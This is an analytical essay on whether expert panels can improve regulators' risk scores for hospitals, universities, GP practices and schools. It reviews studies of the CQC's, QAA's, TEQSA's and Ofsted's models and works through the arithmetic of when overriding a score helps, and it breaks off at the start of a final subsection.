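# Expert Review of Risk Scores in Public Service Regulation: Can Panels Correct the Models?

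## The proposal for expert review and the objection to it

Public regulators oversee many more hospitals, schools, care homes and universities than they can inspect closely. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, is responsible for about 30,000 organisations. Such regulators often use risk-based regulation, in which they estimate how likely each organisation, or provider, is to be performing badly and send inspectors in proportion to that risk. They make this estimate with a risk model, a rule or algorithm that turns data about a provider into a risk score. The score may be a number or a category such as "high risk".

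Risk models make mistakes, and a common response is expert review, in which people who know the sector examine the scores before the regulator makes its final decision. Several experts who do this together, or whose separate judgements the regulator combines, form a panel. Alex Griffiths, a researcher at the London School of Economics, rejected the idea in a few paragraphs of his contribution to *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), a discussion paper by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues. He accepted that experts would correct some errors, but argued that the harm from their wrong changes would outweigh the benefit of their correct ones.

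### Why regulators score risk

The appeal of scoring is easy to see. A regulator that can tell good providers from bad ones in advance can lighten or drop inspections for the good ones and spend the savings on the bad ones, at the same cost to the taxpayer or less. Regulators have always had to choose whom to look at first. Before they had formal frameworks they chose behind closed doors, and supporters of risk scoring wanted the choice made explicit. The British government's 2011 white paper on higher education asked that the frequency of university reviews, and perhaps the need for them, depend on "an objective assessment of a basket of data". (Explicit does not mean public, though. Griffiths notes that regulators rarely publish full details of how they calculate risk.)

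Risk scores can produce two kinds of error. A false positive flags a sound provider as high risk, which burdens it with a needless review and may stigmatise it. A false negative rates a poor provider as low risk, which leaves students or patients with a bad service that nobody is due to inspect. How many errors of each kind a regulator should accept is a matter of policy, as Griffiths pointed out in *Written Evidence from Alex Griffiths*, a submission to Parliament about his research on universities.

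The mix of errors also depends on the base rate, the share of all providers that are actually performing badly. In Griffiths's data on universities, 13 out of 184 reviews ended in an "unsatisfactory" judgement, a base rate of about 7 per cent. A model that never flagged anybody would be right 93 per cent of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss all 13 failures.

In practice, "in fact performing badly" means that inspectors judged the organisation to be performing badly, and Griffiths is wary of inspectors' findings as well as of models. Inspectors spend a short time in a large and specialised organisation, and they may then have to use a single word to describe a hospital trust with several sites and a budget in the billions.

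### Three types of risk model

Griffiths sorts risk models into three loose types. Regulators new to this work tend to start with simple rules, which place each provider in one of a few categories. HEFCE's *A risk-based approach to quality assurance* (2012) describes an arrangement that fits this type well. HEFCE, then the funding council for English universities, asked their reviewer, the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), to visit a provider every six years if it had come through at least two successful reviews of the whole institution, and every four years otherwise. A provider also moved to the four-year interval if, since its last review, the QAA had upheld a concern about it or it had gone through a takeover, a merger or a major expansion. HEFCE had first proposed two labelled "routes" and dropped the labels when institutions worried about their reputations, but the rule still divides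 providers into two groups, and anyone with a provider's file could apply it by hand.

In the next type of model, experts choose the indicators in advance and an algorithm weights them and adds them up. The CQC's Quality and Risk Profiles worked this way. They drew on about 1,000 indicators, such as waiting times, infection rates and staff surveys, and mapped each to one of 16 outcomes of care. Every indicator had a score on a seven-point scale and three weightings. The algorithm combined the weighted scores into a risk score for each outcome, on an eight-point scale. The CQC updated the profiles nine times a year and later replaced them with a much simpler tool that gave equal weight to 150 indicators.

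In machine learning, an algorithm chooses the indicators instead of experts, by searching past data for the combination that best predicts past inspection results. Griffiths and his colleagues at King's College London built such models with the QAA, using thousands of indicators, including 600 sets of company accounts bought from Companies House. Their final model for universities had just three inputs: the change in the proportion of successful applications that came from mature students, the overspend on research budgets, and the change in the share of staff funded mainly by the university itself. They chose these for their statistical power, not for any apparent causal link. A reviewer can ask whether a hospital's high infection rate has an innocent explanation, but it is much less clear what to ask about a university that scores badly because it has admitted more mature students.

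In Griffiths's tests, neither the CQC's tools nor the QAA models usefully predicted what inspectors later found. People began to talk about adding expert judgement in response to results like these.

### Where a reviewer can enter

Experts already help build some of these models by writing the rules or choosing the indicators. Expert review is a separate, later step in which a person looks at one provider's score and decides whether to follow it. A decision that departs from the recommendation based on the score is called an override.

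A regulator can involve its reviewers at several points. They may adjust the score, for instance by moving a provider from "high" to "moderate" after hearing its explanation. They may leave the scores alone and change the order or timing of inspections. HEFCE's rule left some room for this. The QAA could decide whether a successful review for degree-awarding powers counted as one of the two that a provider needed for the longer interval, and HEFCE asked it to consider what other circumstances might justify an earlier visit. Or the reviewers may make the final decision, with the score as one piece of advice. Griffiths has this last arrangement in mind and contrasts it with a system in which the scores set the regulator's priorities automatically.

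The choice affects whether anyone can later evaluate the reviewer's changes. If the regulator records the model's recommendation and then the reviewer's decision, it can count the overrides and check them against inspection results. If the reviewer's judgement goes into the score from the start, the regulator may have no record of what the model alone would have recommended, and so no way to identify what the reviewer changed.

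### Kimber's case for context

Ian Kimber, the QAA's director of quality development, made the case for judgement in a 2015 article on the higher education website Wonkhe, when universities were arguing about the government's planned Teaching Excellence Framework. A group of academics had questioned in an open letter whether students' outcomes are any evidence of teaching quality. Kimber thought they went too far. He gave the example of the student-staff ratio, arguing that prompt, constructive feedback helps students learn and that staff with too many students have less time to give it. A regulator can therefore learn something from the ratio, but only by considering it alongside the trend over time and the way the institution teaches. Kimber wrote that a conservatoire and a research-intensive university "are very different beasts", and he wanted "data plus intelligent contextual analysis".

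Kimber reported the main result of the King's College research, which the QAA had supported, that there was "virtually no predictive link" between a very wide range of indicators and the outcomes of QAA reviews. He took this as a reason to read the data in context, while Griffiths took it as a reason to give up on risk-based review of universities with the data then available. When the findings came out that November, Kimber repeated his view in Times Higher Education's *Risk-based quality assessment 'cannot work', study concludes* (2015). He said that a system that relied on metrics was "not going to work" and that any risk-based approach had to use its metrics "in a contextual setting".

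Roger King also distrusts formal scoring, but for different reasons. In *Risk-based quality assurance in higher education*, he argues that a highly formalised system suits universities badly, because social processes are too messy and a regulator can never collect enough data to predict the future with such precision. Policymakers did adopt the language of context. In 2016, WiredGov's *Revised approach to quality assessment in higher education* reported that England's revised system promised established providers "risk-based and context-sensitive" review arrangements.

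Much of what Kimber meant by context was track record. The QAA had dealt with universities for many years, and he proposed combining that history with robust metrics into a quality profile of each provider, which would determine how often and how thoroughly the QAA reviewed it. He does not address the fact that Griffiths had already included past review results and complaints made to the QAA in his models, and the models still failed. Context can therefore help only if it adds information that was not in the data, or a way of reading the data that the algorithms did not find.

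Kimber's article argues for contextual analysis, but it does not describe a panel or say who would do the analysis and whether they would make the final decision. The panel comes from Griffiths, who reports that the QAA suggested experts should review the output of any risk model and make the final decision. He cites Kimber's article for this, and has also cited the government's 2015 green paper on higher education. The proposal he attacks is therefore more specific than the one in Kimber's article.

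### The Australian model

Kimber did point to a working example, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which regulates higher education in Australia. He had led regulation and review there before joining the QAA in February 2015. He wrote that people's description of TEQSA as driven by metrics was misleading, because the agency never looked at its data in isolation. He admitted that the start had been rough. TEQSA demanded a lot of data, universities complained that it took too little account of their circumstances, and the agency came under review within two years of opening. By 2015 it was updating its risk assessment of every provider each year.

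TEQSA (2025) set out the procedure in the version of its risk assessment framework published a decade after Kimber's article. Staff first gathered student, staffing and financial data, mostly from existing national collections. They considered the provider's history and its approach to teaching, compared each indicator with a threshold, and then weighed everything together to reach overall ratings of high, moderate or low for risk to students and for risk to the provider's financial position. TEQSA called the overall rating a "qualitative expert judgement". It kept the thresholds confidential and stressed, in its answers to providers' questions in *Risk assessment*, that they were "not the sole determinant" of a rating. The provider then saw a provisional assessment and had three weeks to send evidence that might change it. The ratings mattered because a provider rated low on both counts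 could renew its registration with less evidence if it met some other criteria.

According to slides by TEQSA (2017), a risk rating combines thresholds, context, regulatory history, the provider's own risk management and the "analyst's professional judgement". This judgement comes from an analyst rather than a panel, and it enters while the rating is being made, so there is no separate model score to compare it with.

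TEQSA gave providers examples of context that might change a rating. A regional college might have a high drop-out rate because many of its students transfer to another institution. A provider might have an unusual number of students per teacher because its way of teaching needs different staffing, but in that case TEQSA wanted evidence that the method worked, including strong student outcomes. Most of the examples in TEQSA's *Risk ratings* would lower the provider's risk rating, and TEQSA noted that it had chosen them with that in mind, though it might sometimes raise a rating instead. A process that invites providers to reply naturally leans this way, because a college has good reason to explain away a bad figure but no reason to volunteer that a good one makes it look better than it is. Such replies can therefore remove false positives but are a poor way to find false negatives.

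In November 2025, however, the Australian regulator TEQSA announced that it would stop publishing annual risk assessments of individual providers. The draft framework that TEQSA (2026) put out for consultation in March 2026 lists eight areas of risk, from corporate governance to research, but assigns no risk ratings or scores. TEQSA describes the draft as a structured basis for regulatory judgement, which would no longer be used to adjust a score.

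### The Oxford example

Griffiths gives supporters of expert review a good example. Suppose a risk model for universities includes contact hours, the time students spend being taught. Few contact hours can be a sign that a university is neglecting its students, so the model raises the risk score of any university with a low figure. The University of Oxford has a low figure, so its score rises, and if the other indicators do not offset this, Oxford moves towards the front of the queue for inspection.

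A specialist in higher education knows that the figure is low because Oxford teaches much of its material through individual tuition, which gives students fewer hours of teaching but far more attention in each. The usual inference from the figure is therefore wrong, even though the figure is accurate. The specialist discounts the indicator and Oxford moves back down the list, which frees an inspection for a university that may need it more. This is a correct override, meaning that it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right one.

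Another university might have equally few contact hours, and its managers might also say that they teach in small groups. A reviewer with Oxford in mind finds the explanation plausible and lowers the score. If the small groups hardly ever meet, the model was right and the reviewer has made a harmful override, because a poor provider that was due for inspection has become a false negative. The two cases may feel much the same to the reviewer. The difference is whether the explanation is true, so TEQSA sensibly demands evidence of strong student outcomes.

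Reputation makes this harder. When Griffiths ran his university model on data from 2012/13, it placed three of the top ten universities in the *Guardian* league table among those most likely to fail a review. Most specialists would surely have removed all three from the list. Griffiths thought chance associations in the data were the more likely explanation for the result, but he left open the possibility that some highly ranked universities had problems nobody knew about. The Oxford example supports overriding a score because of a fact about how a university teaches, not because the university is famous, but the record of the decision might look identical in either case.

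### Griffiths's objection, claim by claim

Griffiths doubts the specialist because people are prone to "numerous heuristics and biases". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer to a hard question. For example, a busy reviewer who is asked whether a university is looking after its students may instead answer the easier question of whether it is well known, without noticing the switch. A bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction, as when reviewers are regularly too kind to famous institutions. Judgement can also suffer from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when two reviewers read the same file and only one sends in the inspectors. Griffiths does not mention noise in his objection, but it can turn a right recommendation into a wrong one just as bias can.

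The objection is brief and combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, so it helps to list them separately with the sources he gives.

1. Experts do spot some of a model's errors. Griffiths concedes this and offers the Oxford example, without citing a study.
2. Their correct changes "are outweighed by incorrect interventions". For this he cites *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.
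3. Experts are at best as good as simple models at making decisions. His source is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by William Grove and colleagues (2000).
4. Experts who have a simple model's output in front of them still do worse than the model by itself. Here he cites a 1968 article by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg and a 2009 book on investing by James Montier.
5. "A bad model is not made good by humans interpreting it." This is his own conclusion, and he cites nobody for it.

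The works he cites come from psychology and finance, and none is a study of a panel reviewing a regulator's risk scores. Applying their claims to the QAA or the CQC therefore requires extrapolation.

Comparing an expert working alone with a formula working alone provides little direct evidence about expert review, because a reviewer sees the score and can leave it in place. Overrides can help or harm only when the reviewer and the score disagree. The claim about experts who see the model's output is much closer to what a panel would do, and much of the objection's force depends on it.

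The word "outweighed" is also ambiguous. It may mean that harmful overrides outnumber correct ones, which a regulator could establish by counting, or that they do more damage in total than the correct ones do good. A panel that ordered nine needless inspections and caught one dangerous hospital would have made more harmful overrides than correct ones, but it might still be worth having.

When a study finds that a formula beats experts, the formula must have had some predictive power, almost by construction. Griffiths's complaint about the QAA and CQC models is that they had next to none. A reviewer who overrides a score no better than a coin toss therefore loses very little of the information that would be lost by wrongly overriding a good one. Such a reviewer may still add nothing, and the regulator may do better to look for new data, as Griffiths proposes. He suggests training machines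 to classify the millions of comments that students and patients leave, which no panel could read, and tracking how students engage with online learning. But his objection requires both that experts spoil good models and that they cannot improve on useless ones, and evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

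## Tests of the regulators' risk models against inspection results

How much a panel can improve or worsen a set of risk scores depends on how good the scores already are. Researchers have tested the scores for hospitals, universities, general practices and schools in similar ways, by checking whether data from before an inspection predicted the rating that inspectors then gave. The models for hospitals and universities mostly predicted ratings poorly. Some models for general practices and schools have done much better.

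### From Quality and Risk Profiles to Intelligent Monitoring

The CQC's Quality and Risk Profiles used some 1,400 indicators. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) explains the large number partly as a way to stop hospitals from concentrating on a few targets, as they had learned to do under an earlier system of star ratings. But inspectors found so many indicators hard to use, and one official told the researchers that the profiles "had very little traction with inspectors or really with providers". NHS data also tended to arrive months late. Most of it described a whole trust, which may run several hospitals, so good results at one site could hide bad ones at another.

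After several failures to detect poor care, the CQC took the advice of the management consultants McKinsey & Company and in 2013 replaced the profiles with Intelligent Monitoring. Its 150 or so indicators included death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports and surveys of staff and patients. On each indicator a trust received 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, usually according to how far its figure lay from the norm or from a target. The CQC added these up and divided by the worst total that the trust could have had:

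R = 100 × (sum of the indicator scores) ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

Suppose that 140 indicators apply to a trust, and that ten are at "risk" and two at "elevated risk". The trust scores 14 out of a possible 280, so R is 5 per cent, which puts it in band 3 of six. Band 1, the highest risk, started at 7 per cent. Bands 2 to 5 started at 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 per cent, and band 6 covered everything lower.

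The cut-offs were close together. One more elevated risk would take this imaginary trust to 5.7 per cent and into band 2. Every indicator had the same weight, so the extra points could come from low flu vaccine uptake among staff or from "never events", mistakes such as operating on the wrong part of the body.

The CQC changed a trust's band by hand in only two circumstances. It put trusts in special measures, the regime for hospitals whose managers could not fix the problems themselves, in the top band, and it marked recently inspected trusts as such. It never changed the underlying score, so the tool's own predictions stayed on record.

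### Intelligent Monitoring and 103 hospital inspections

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared hospital trusts' risk scores with their CQC inspection ratings. The ratings were published between October 2013 and September 2015 and came from 103 inspections of 90 trusts, a little over half of the hospital trusts in England. Large teams of inspectors and clinicians had visited each trust and rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The researchers matched each rating with the trust's latest risk score before the visit. These scores were on average 77 days old at the time of the visit.

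They first tried to predict which of the four ratings a trust would get, but the score was no use for this. They then tried the easier task of separating trusts performing well (outstanding or good) from those performing poorly (the other two ratings). They counted bands 1 to 3 as high risk, as the CQC itself did.

| | Performing well | Performing poorly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 50 |
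| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Total | 21 | 82 | 103 |

The tool correctly flagged 39 poor trusts and passed 10 good ones, so it was right about 49 of the 103 trusts, or 47.6 per cent. Its 54 errors were 11 good trusts that it flagged (false positives) and 43 poor trusts that it passed (false negatives). The paper swaps these two labels in its discussion of this table. Calling every trust poor, without using the data, would have been right for 82 trusts, or about 80 per cent.

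Calling every trust poor would not help the CQC choose which ones to inspect, so a fairer comparison is between the high-risk and low-risk trusts. Poor performance was found in 78 per cent of the high-risk trusts and 81 per cent of the low-risk ones. The CQC would have found poor care about as often by choosing trusts at random.

These figures depend on where the line between high and low risk is drawn, so the researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen poor provider as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Intelligent Monitoring it was 0.540. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.321 to 0.599, is centred on 0.46, so either the estimate or the interval was probably reversed (subtracted from 1). Either way, the interval includes 0.5.

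The score was slightly better at identifying the 13 trusts that inspectors rated inadequate. When only band 1 counted as high risk, the score flagged six of them and missed seven. It also flagged 21 trusts that were not rated inadequate. About 22 per cent of the trusts in band 1 were inadequate, against 9 per cent of the rest. This cut-off gave the best result of those the team tried, so the figures overstate how well the score performs.

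For a panel, the mix of errors matters as much as their number. Four out of five errors were false negatives. If experts had reviewed only the trusts that the tool flagged, they could have removed at most 11 false positives and would have missed the other 43 errors. To correct those, they would have had to read the files of apparently safe hospitals and find reasons for concern.

### Reweighting the hospital indicators

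Griffiths and colleagues suspected that equal weights were part of the problem and suggested using machine learning to look for a better combination. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, looked for better weights after the CQC had inspected all 156 acute hospital trusts. Many indicators had missing data, so they used 57 indicators and the 120 trusts that had complete data for them. They used regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best fit past results. The reweighted indicators gave the correct rating for 72 per cent of trusts.

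The team had calculated these weights from the same trusts whose ratings it was predicting. For a proper test, it fitted the weights to the half of the trusts that the CQC had inspected first and used them to predict the ratings of the other half. The model correctly predicted all the ratings in the first half but only 24 per cent in the second, about one percentage point better than chance. This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance variation in its data along with any real pattern. With 57 weights to adjust and only about 60 trusts, the regression could match almost any set of ratings. Several weights had the wrong sign, so that a worse figure improved the predicted rating. The team also tried machine learning but found no useful model.

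The way the CQC turned its data into scores of 0, 1 and 2 may be partly to blame. On the safety indicators, 94 per cent of scores were 0, although inspectors later found large differences between trusts. A hospital just short of the threshold on every indicator looked as safe as one with excellent figures throughout.

The test was also hard, because most of the good and outstanding trusts were inspected in the second half of the cycle. The model was therefore trained on a worse group of hospitals than the group it had to predict. Allen and colleagues took the order of visits as a sign that the CQC had some success in inspecting weaker trusts first. Its managers had considered more than the score when they planned the visits, so they may have known something that the indicators did not contain. But trusts inspected later also had more time to improve and to learn what inspectors wanted, so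 the order of visits is weak evidence that the managers judged well.

### Universities and colleges

Griffiths's research with the QAA used even more indicators and had even fewer failures to learn from. The data covered 858 reviews of 699 providers between 2007 and 2014. He analysed universities, further education colleges and the mostly private "alternative providers" separately.

For universities, Griffiths compared about 1,700 indicators with the results of 184 reviews, 13 of which were unsatisfactory. With so many indicators, some will match the results by chance. Even if none were related to quality, about 85 would appear statistically significant, because the usual test has a false positive rate of 1 in 20. He found no more strong correlations than chance would produce.

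Griffiths's best model ranked the universities by risk. Working down the list from the top, the QAA would have needed 174 of the 184 reviews to find all 13 failures. This is a harsh way to score a model, since one badly placed university can ruin the result. Halfway down the list, the QAA would have found 11 of the 13, compared with six or seven in a random order. But 13 failures were too few to hold any back for testing, so Griffiths tested the model on the same reviews he had used to build it. The 100 per cent figure for hospitals has the same weakness.

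Griffiths's model for colleges placed 18 of the 20 unsatisfactory colleges in the riskier half of the list, which looked as good as the result for universities. But when the QAA completed some new reviews, the model did worse than chance on them. The QAA would have done better to start with the colleges the model rated safest. One of the model's three indicators was odd from the start, since colleges that had passed an earlier comparable review were more likely to fail the next one. Griffiths thought the likely reason was that the QAA had reviewed these colleges more recently, when its method was tougher and their budgets were tighter.

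The best results were for alternative providers. Small, young providers with weak finances and no earlier QAA review were the most likely to fail, and 28 of the 33 failures were in the riskier half of the list. Griffiths had enough reviews here to keep back a fifth for testing. On those, the model did marginally better than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 47 reviews, with perhaps seven failures among them, were probably too few to show whether the model worked. Griffiths was more positive in a 2016 article for an LSE magazine, writing that the model had performed similarly on additional reviews. Even without the model, most people who know the sector would want an early look at a new college with little money and no track record.

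### General practices

Small samples are much less of a problem for general practices. In *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,988 practices with complete data on 32 of the CQC's indicators, which covered patient satisfaction, prescribing and the care of chronic conditions. Their model predicted the right rating for 79.7 per cent of practices. However, inspectors had rated 80.5 per cent of these practices good, so predicting "good" every time would have been right slightly more often. The model did not identify any of the 172 inadequate practices. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.097.

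Allen and colleagues concluded that the predictions were little more than chance, but their table of results also supports a kinder reading. The model gave 232 practices a rating below good, and 108 of these (47 per cent) did turn out to be below good, compared with 15 per cent of all practices. A flagged practice was therefore about three times as likely as the average one to be poor. The model's real failing was that it flagged so few and missed 792 of the 900 poor practices. This was partly because the team rounded each prediction to the nearest rating, and most of them rounded to "good". A regulator that only wants to know whom to visit first can use the order of the predictions and skip the rounding. The team did also try a simple split between good and poor practices, and found too much overlap between the two groups to separate them. (All these figures come from the practices used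 to fit the model, though overfitting is a much smaller worry with 32 indicators and nearly 6,000 practices.)

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) reports a much stronger result. The team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, built a model from the CQC's published clinical indicators, official statistics, detailed prescribing data and the text of 99,644 patient reviews. The team calculated that the CQC could have found 95 per cent of inadequate practices by inspecting the 20 per cent the model rated riskiest. With the same number of inspections, a similar model that used only the public part of Intelligent Monitoring would have found 30 per cent of them, and random selection would have found 20 per cent. The old indicators therefore had some predictive value, and the new data appears to have added a great deal.

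Even with this model, about nine in ten visits would have gone to practices rated better than inadequate, because only about 2 per cent of practices were inadequate. Some of the better-rated practices required improvement, however. The result also concerns inspections that had already taken place. After what happened to the models for hospitals and colleges, a regulator would want to see it repeated on later inspections before giving up any visits.

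The Behavioural Insights Team had much less success with care homes. It concluded that either it needed more data on care homes or they were poorly suited to machine learning. Whether a risk model works therefore seems to depend heavily on the sector, and a panel reviewing scores for both general practices and care homes would have good reason to trust the general practice scores more.

### Schools

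Some of the best predictions have been for schools. In the same project, the Behavioural Insights Team found that 65 per cent of the schools that inspectors rated below good were among the 10 per cent that its model ranked as riskiest, and 87 per cent were among the riskiest 20 per cent.

Tierney, Luard and McCarthy (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Help Identify Underperforming Schools?*, studied 2,132 state secondary schools in England that had full inspections between 2011 and 2019. They used public data on exam results, staff, pupils, local deprivation and each school's previous rating. They trained five kinds of model on half the schools and tested them on the other half. All five beat random selection. Versions of logistic regression with a penalty for overfitting had slightly higher AUCs than the others, and the random forest, the only more complex method, came last. The researchers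 inferred that the relationship between the data and the ratings is probably simple.

The test was easier than the one a regulator faces. Tierney and colleagues did not divide the schools by date, so the models could train on inspections from the same years as those they predicted. One input also recorded whether the latest inspection had changed from a short visit to a full one. Inspectors make that change when they find evidence that a school's performance has shifted, so a regulator could not know about it before the inspection.

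Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a good school is likely to decline. According to Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for good state funded schools*, staff test the model on inspections from a different period to the ones it learned from. This is closer to how the model is used in practice, and the models for hospitals and colleges failed this kind of check.

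### Patient feedback and other text

In *Wisdom of patients* (2017), Griffiths and Meghan Leaver, his colleague at the LSE, tried out his proposal to use patients' comments. They collected comments from Facebook, Twitter and two patient feedback websites, and gave each hospital or trust the average star rating of its comments over the previous 90 days. They compared these averages with the results of 456 CQC inspections.

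Tweets have no star ratings, so the researchers needed software to classify and rate them. Of 1.3 million tweets, only about 21,000 were usable comments on care. Griffiths classified about 23,000 tweets by hand, and the researchers trained one model to identify comments about the quality of care and another to rate each comment from one to five stars. The second model's ratings were correct 79 per cent of the time and within one star 91 per cent of the time.

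The patients' score did predict the inspectors' ratings. Of the 80 hospitals with the lowest scores, 70 (87.5 per cent) had a rating below good, compared with 72 per cent expected from random choice. For the 50 lowest-scoring trusts, the figure was 86 per cent, compared with 71 per cent. The improvement is smaller than for general practices and schools, but it is easier to trust because the score is a plain average, and the researchers did not adjust any weights to fit the inspection results.

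The score also missed 16 of the 30 inadequate hospitals, which were outside the bottom 80, and 44 per cent of organisations rated below good had an above-average score. Patients were better at recognising good hospitals than bad ones, perhaps because some serious failings are hard for them to see. Griffiths and Leaver advised the CQC to use the score alongside figures such as death rates and staffing levels.

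Working with one local authority, the Behavioural Insights Team used a model to look for children's social care cases that social workers had marked for no further action but that came back within three months and led to a child protection plan or to the child going into care. Using only the text of the case notes, the model picked out just under 6 per cent of all cases, and these included 45.6 per cent of those that came back in this way. The study is about families, not providers, but it bears directly on the argument about context because the model found signs of trouble in notes written by experts who had already decided to close the cases.

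Regulators now routinely use text of this kind. QAA's *Data-driven risk-based quality regulation* describes how the CQC and the Food Standards Agency look for patterns of risk in the mood of social media posts, and Ofsted's model uses complaints about schools and answers to its questionnaire for parents. The projects from 2017 also used much older methods than today's language models, which can follow a long complaint or an inspection report far better. Part of the case for human review has been that only a person could read such documents. As software does more of the reading, a panel's advantage shrinks towards knowledge that nobody has written down. But better reading will improve the scores only if the documents contain signs of what inspectors later find, and the way to check is still to test the model on inspections that were not used to build it.

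### Limits of the tests

All these tests need inspection results, and a regulator has results only for the providers it inspected. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. The table for Intelligent Monitoring shows how badly it can mislead a regulator. If the CQC had visited only the 50 high-risk trusts, it would have found poor care at 39 of them and might have concluded that its tool worked well, because it was right 78 per cent of the time. It would not have known that 43 of the other 53 trusts were poor as well.

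The CQC avoided the worst of this by promising to inspect every hospital trust at least once, and the QAA had reviewed nearly every provider. Even so, Griffiths and colleagues had data only on the trusts inspected first. They acknowledged that the CQC might have brought some visits forward or delayed others because of information not in the score, and they could not tell which way this would bias their results. The problem is more serious for schools. Ofsted gave good and outstanding schools short visits that produced no new grade, unless inspectors found signs of a marked change. Tierney and colleagues needed schools with two full inspections, so their sample probably contains too few schools that were good and stayed good. They also found that the year of a school's previous inspection helped predict its rating. They attributed this to how Ofsted chooses schools to inspect, so their models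 may partly reflect Ofsted's timetable.

The conclusion that Intelligent Monitoring "cannot predict" quality is also a little stronger than the data supports, because the sample was small. With only 13 inadequate trusts, the confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.450 to 0.783, so the tool may have been worthless or fairly useful for identifying them.

The standards also change. Beaussier and colleagues counted four times in 20 years that the Department of Health redefined the quality of care regulators had to enforce. The inspection framework for schools has changed too, and Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025) was the last set of official statistics under the old one. A model trained to predict the old judgements may predict the new ones less well, and it will take some years of inspections to find out.

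The last difficulty is that the inspection ratings used to test the models are themselves expert judgements made after a short visit. Inspectors do not always agree, and an official told Beaussier and colleagues that an inspector would have to be "very lucky" to spot care that is only bad some of the time. If the ratings depend a good deal on chance, even a perfect measure of quality would predict them poorly, so some of the models' failures in this section may be due to errors in the inspections. Inspection error cannot explain all of them, because patients' comments did predict the CQC's hospital ratings, which they could not have done if those ratings were purely random.

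A model can also predict ratings accurately for the wrong reason. Exam results were the best predictors of school ratings, but Ofsted's inspectors look at exam results when deciding on a rating, so the model may reflect what impresses inspectors more than what makes a good school. Similarly, if a panel's members come from the same profession as the inspectors and share their assumptions, the panel's overrides will tend to match the later ratings even where those assumptions are mistaken.

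## The arithmetic of when overriding a score helps

Whether reviewers' correct changes outweigh their harmful ones depends on three numbers, one describing the model and two describing the reviewers. Suppose a risk score has only two categories, high and low, so that changing a wrong score always makes it right and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Let e be the model's error rate, the share of providers it puts in the wrong category. Let s be the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of the model's correct scores that they change.

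As a share of all providers, the reviewers correct es and spoil (1 − e)f. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

net gain = es − (1 − e)f

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

s/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct scores for each wrong one. If a model is right four times out of five, there are four correct scores for every error, so reviewers must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong score as a right one. Reitich (2026) derived the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* for language models that revise earlier answers. The required ratio is 3 when 75 per cent of the first answers are right and 19 when 95 per cent are. At 95 per cent, reviewers who spoil more than one correct score in 19 do net harm even if they catch every error.

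### One reviewer and three models

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's errors (s = 0.5) and wrongly changes 15 per cent of its correct scores (f = 0.15). The table shows the results when this reviewer checks 200 providers scored by each of three models.

| Model's error rate (e) | Errors corrected | Correct scores spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
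| 0.2 | 20 of 40 | 24 of 160 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| 0.4 | 40 of 80 | 18 of 120 | 60% | 71% | +11 |
| 0.5 | 50 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but lowers the accuracy of the first model and raises that of the other two. Review improves accuracy only when the model's error rate is above f/(s + f), or about 23 per cent. The best model without review has the highest accuracy in the table. A regulator with the worst model would gain 17.5 percentage points of accuracy by hiring this reviewer and 30 by switching to the best model.

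The objection that Griffiths made in Andrews and colleagues therefore holds only for some values of e, s and f, and not for every model. Intelligent Monitoring was wrong about 52 per cent of hospital trusts. For harmful overrides to outnumber correct ones there, reviewers would have to spoil its correct scores at a higher rate than they fixed its errors. Somebody who reversed scores at random would be expected to do both at the same rate, and so to fix more scores than they spoiled.

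But the benefit depends heavily on which scores the panel reviews. Griffiths and colleagues found that the tool's high-risk list had about 3.5 correct scores for every wrong one, while its low-risk list had more than four wrong scores for every correct one. The reviewer in the table would correct five or six wrong scores on the high-risk list and make about six correct ones wrong, for no net gain. On the low-risk list, the same reviewer would correct 21 or 22 and make one or two wrong.

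### What a useless score leaves to the reviewers

When e is 0.5, the net gain is (s − f)/2, which is positive if s is greater than f, meaning that reviewers change wrong scores more often than right ones. Each score is as likely to be wrong as right, so it cannot help them tell which ones to change, and the whole gain comes from their own knowledge.

This makes precise Griffiths's remark that a bad model "is not made good by humans interpreting it". He is right that a worthless score contains nothing to interpret, so reviewers with no other information will change right and wrong scores at the same rate and accuracy will not improve. Reviewers with other information can still improve it. If they ignored the score and judged 65 per cent of providers correctly, s would be 0.65 and f would be 0.35. Accuracy would rise from 50 to 65 per cent without any use of the model, so the regulator could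 save its cost.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detected deception with help from a good model and a bad one. The good model had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, which fell to 0.76 when people used it to make the judgements. The bad model had an AUC of 0.54, and people who used it reached 0.57, which was not a statistically significant improvement. These participants seem to have had little skill of their own, so they could add little to the bad model and were likely to do worse when they overrode the good one. Specialists in hospitals or universities may know more about their subject, but that has to be measured.

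### Why the reviewers' rates may change with the model

The table assumes that s and f stay the same whichever model the reviewer is checking. There are several reasons to doubt this.

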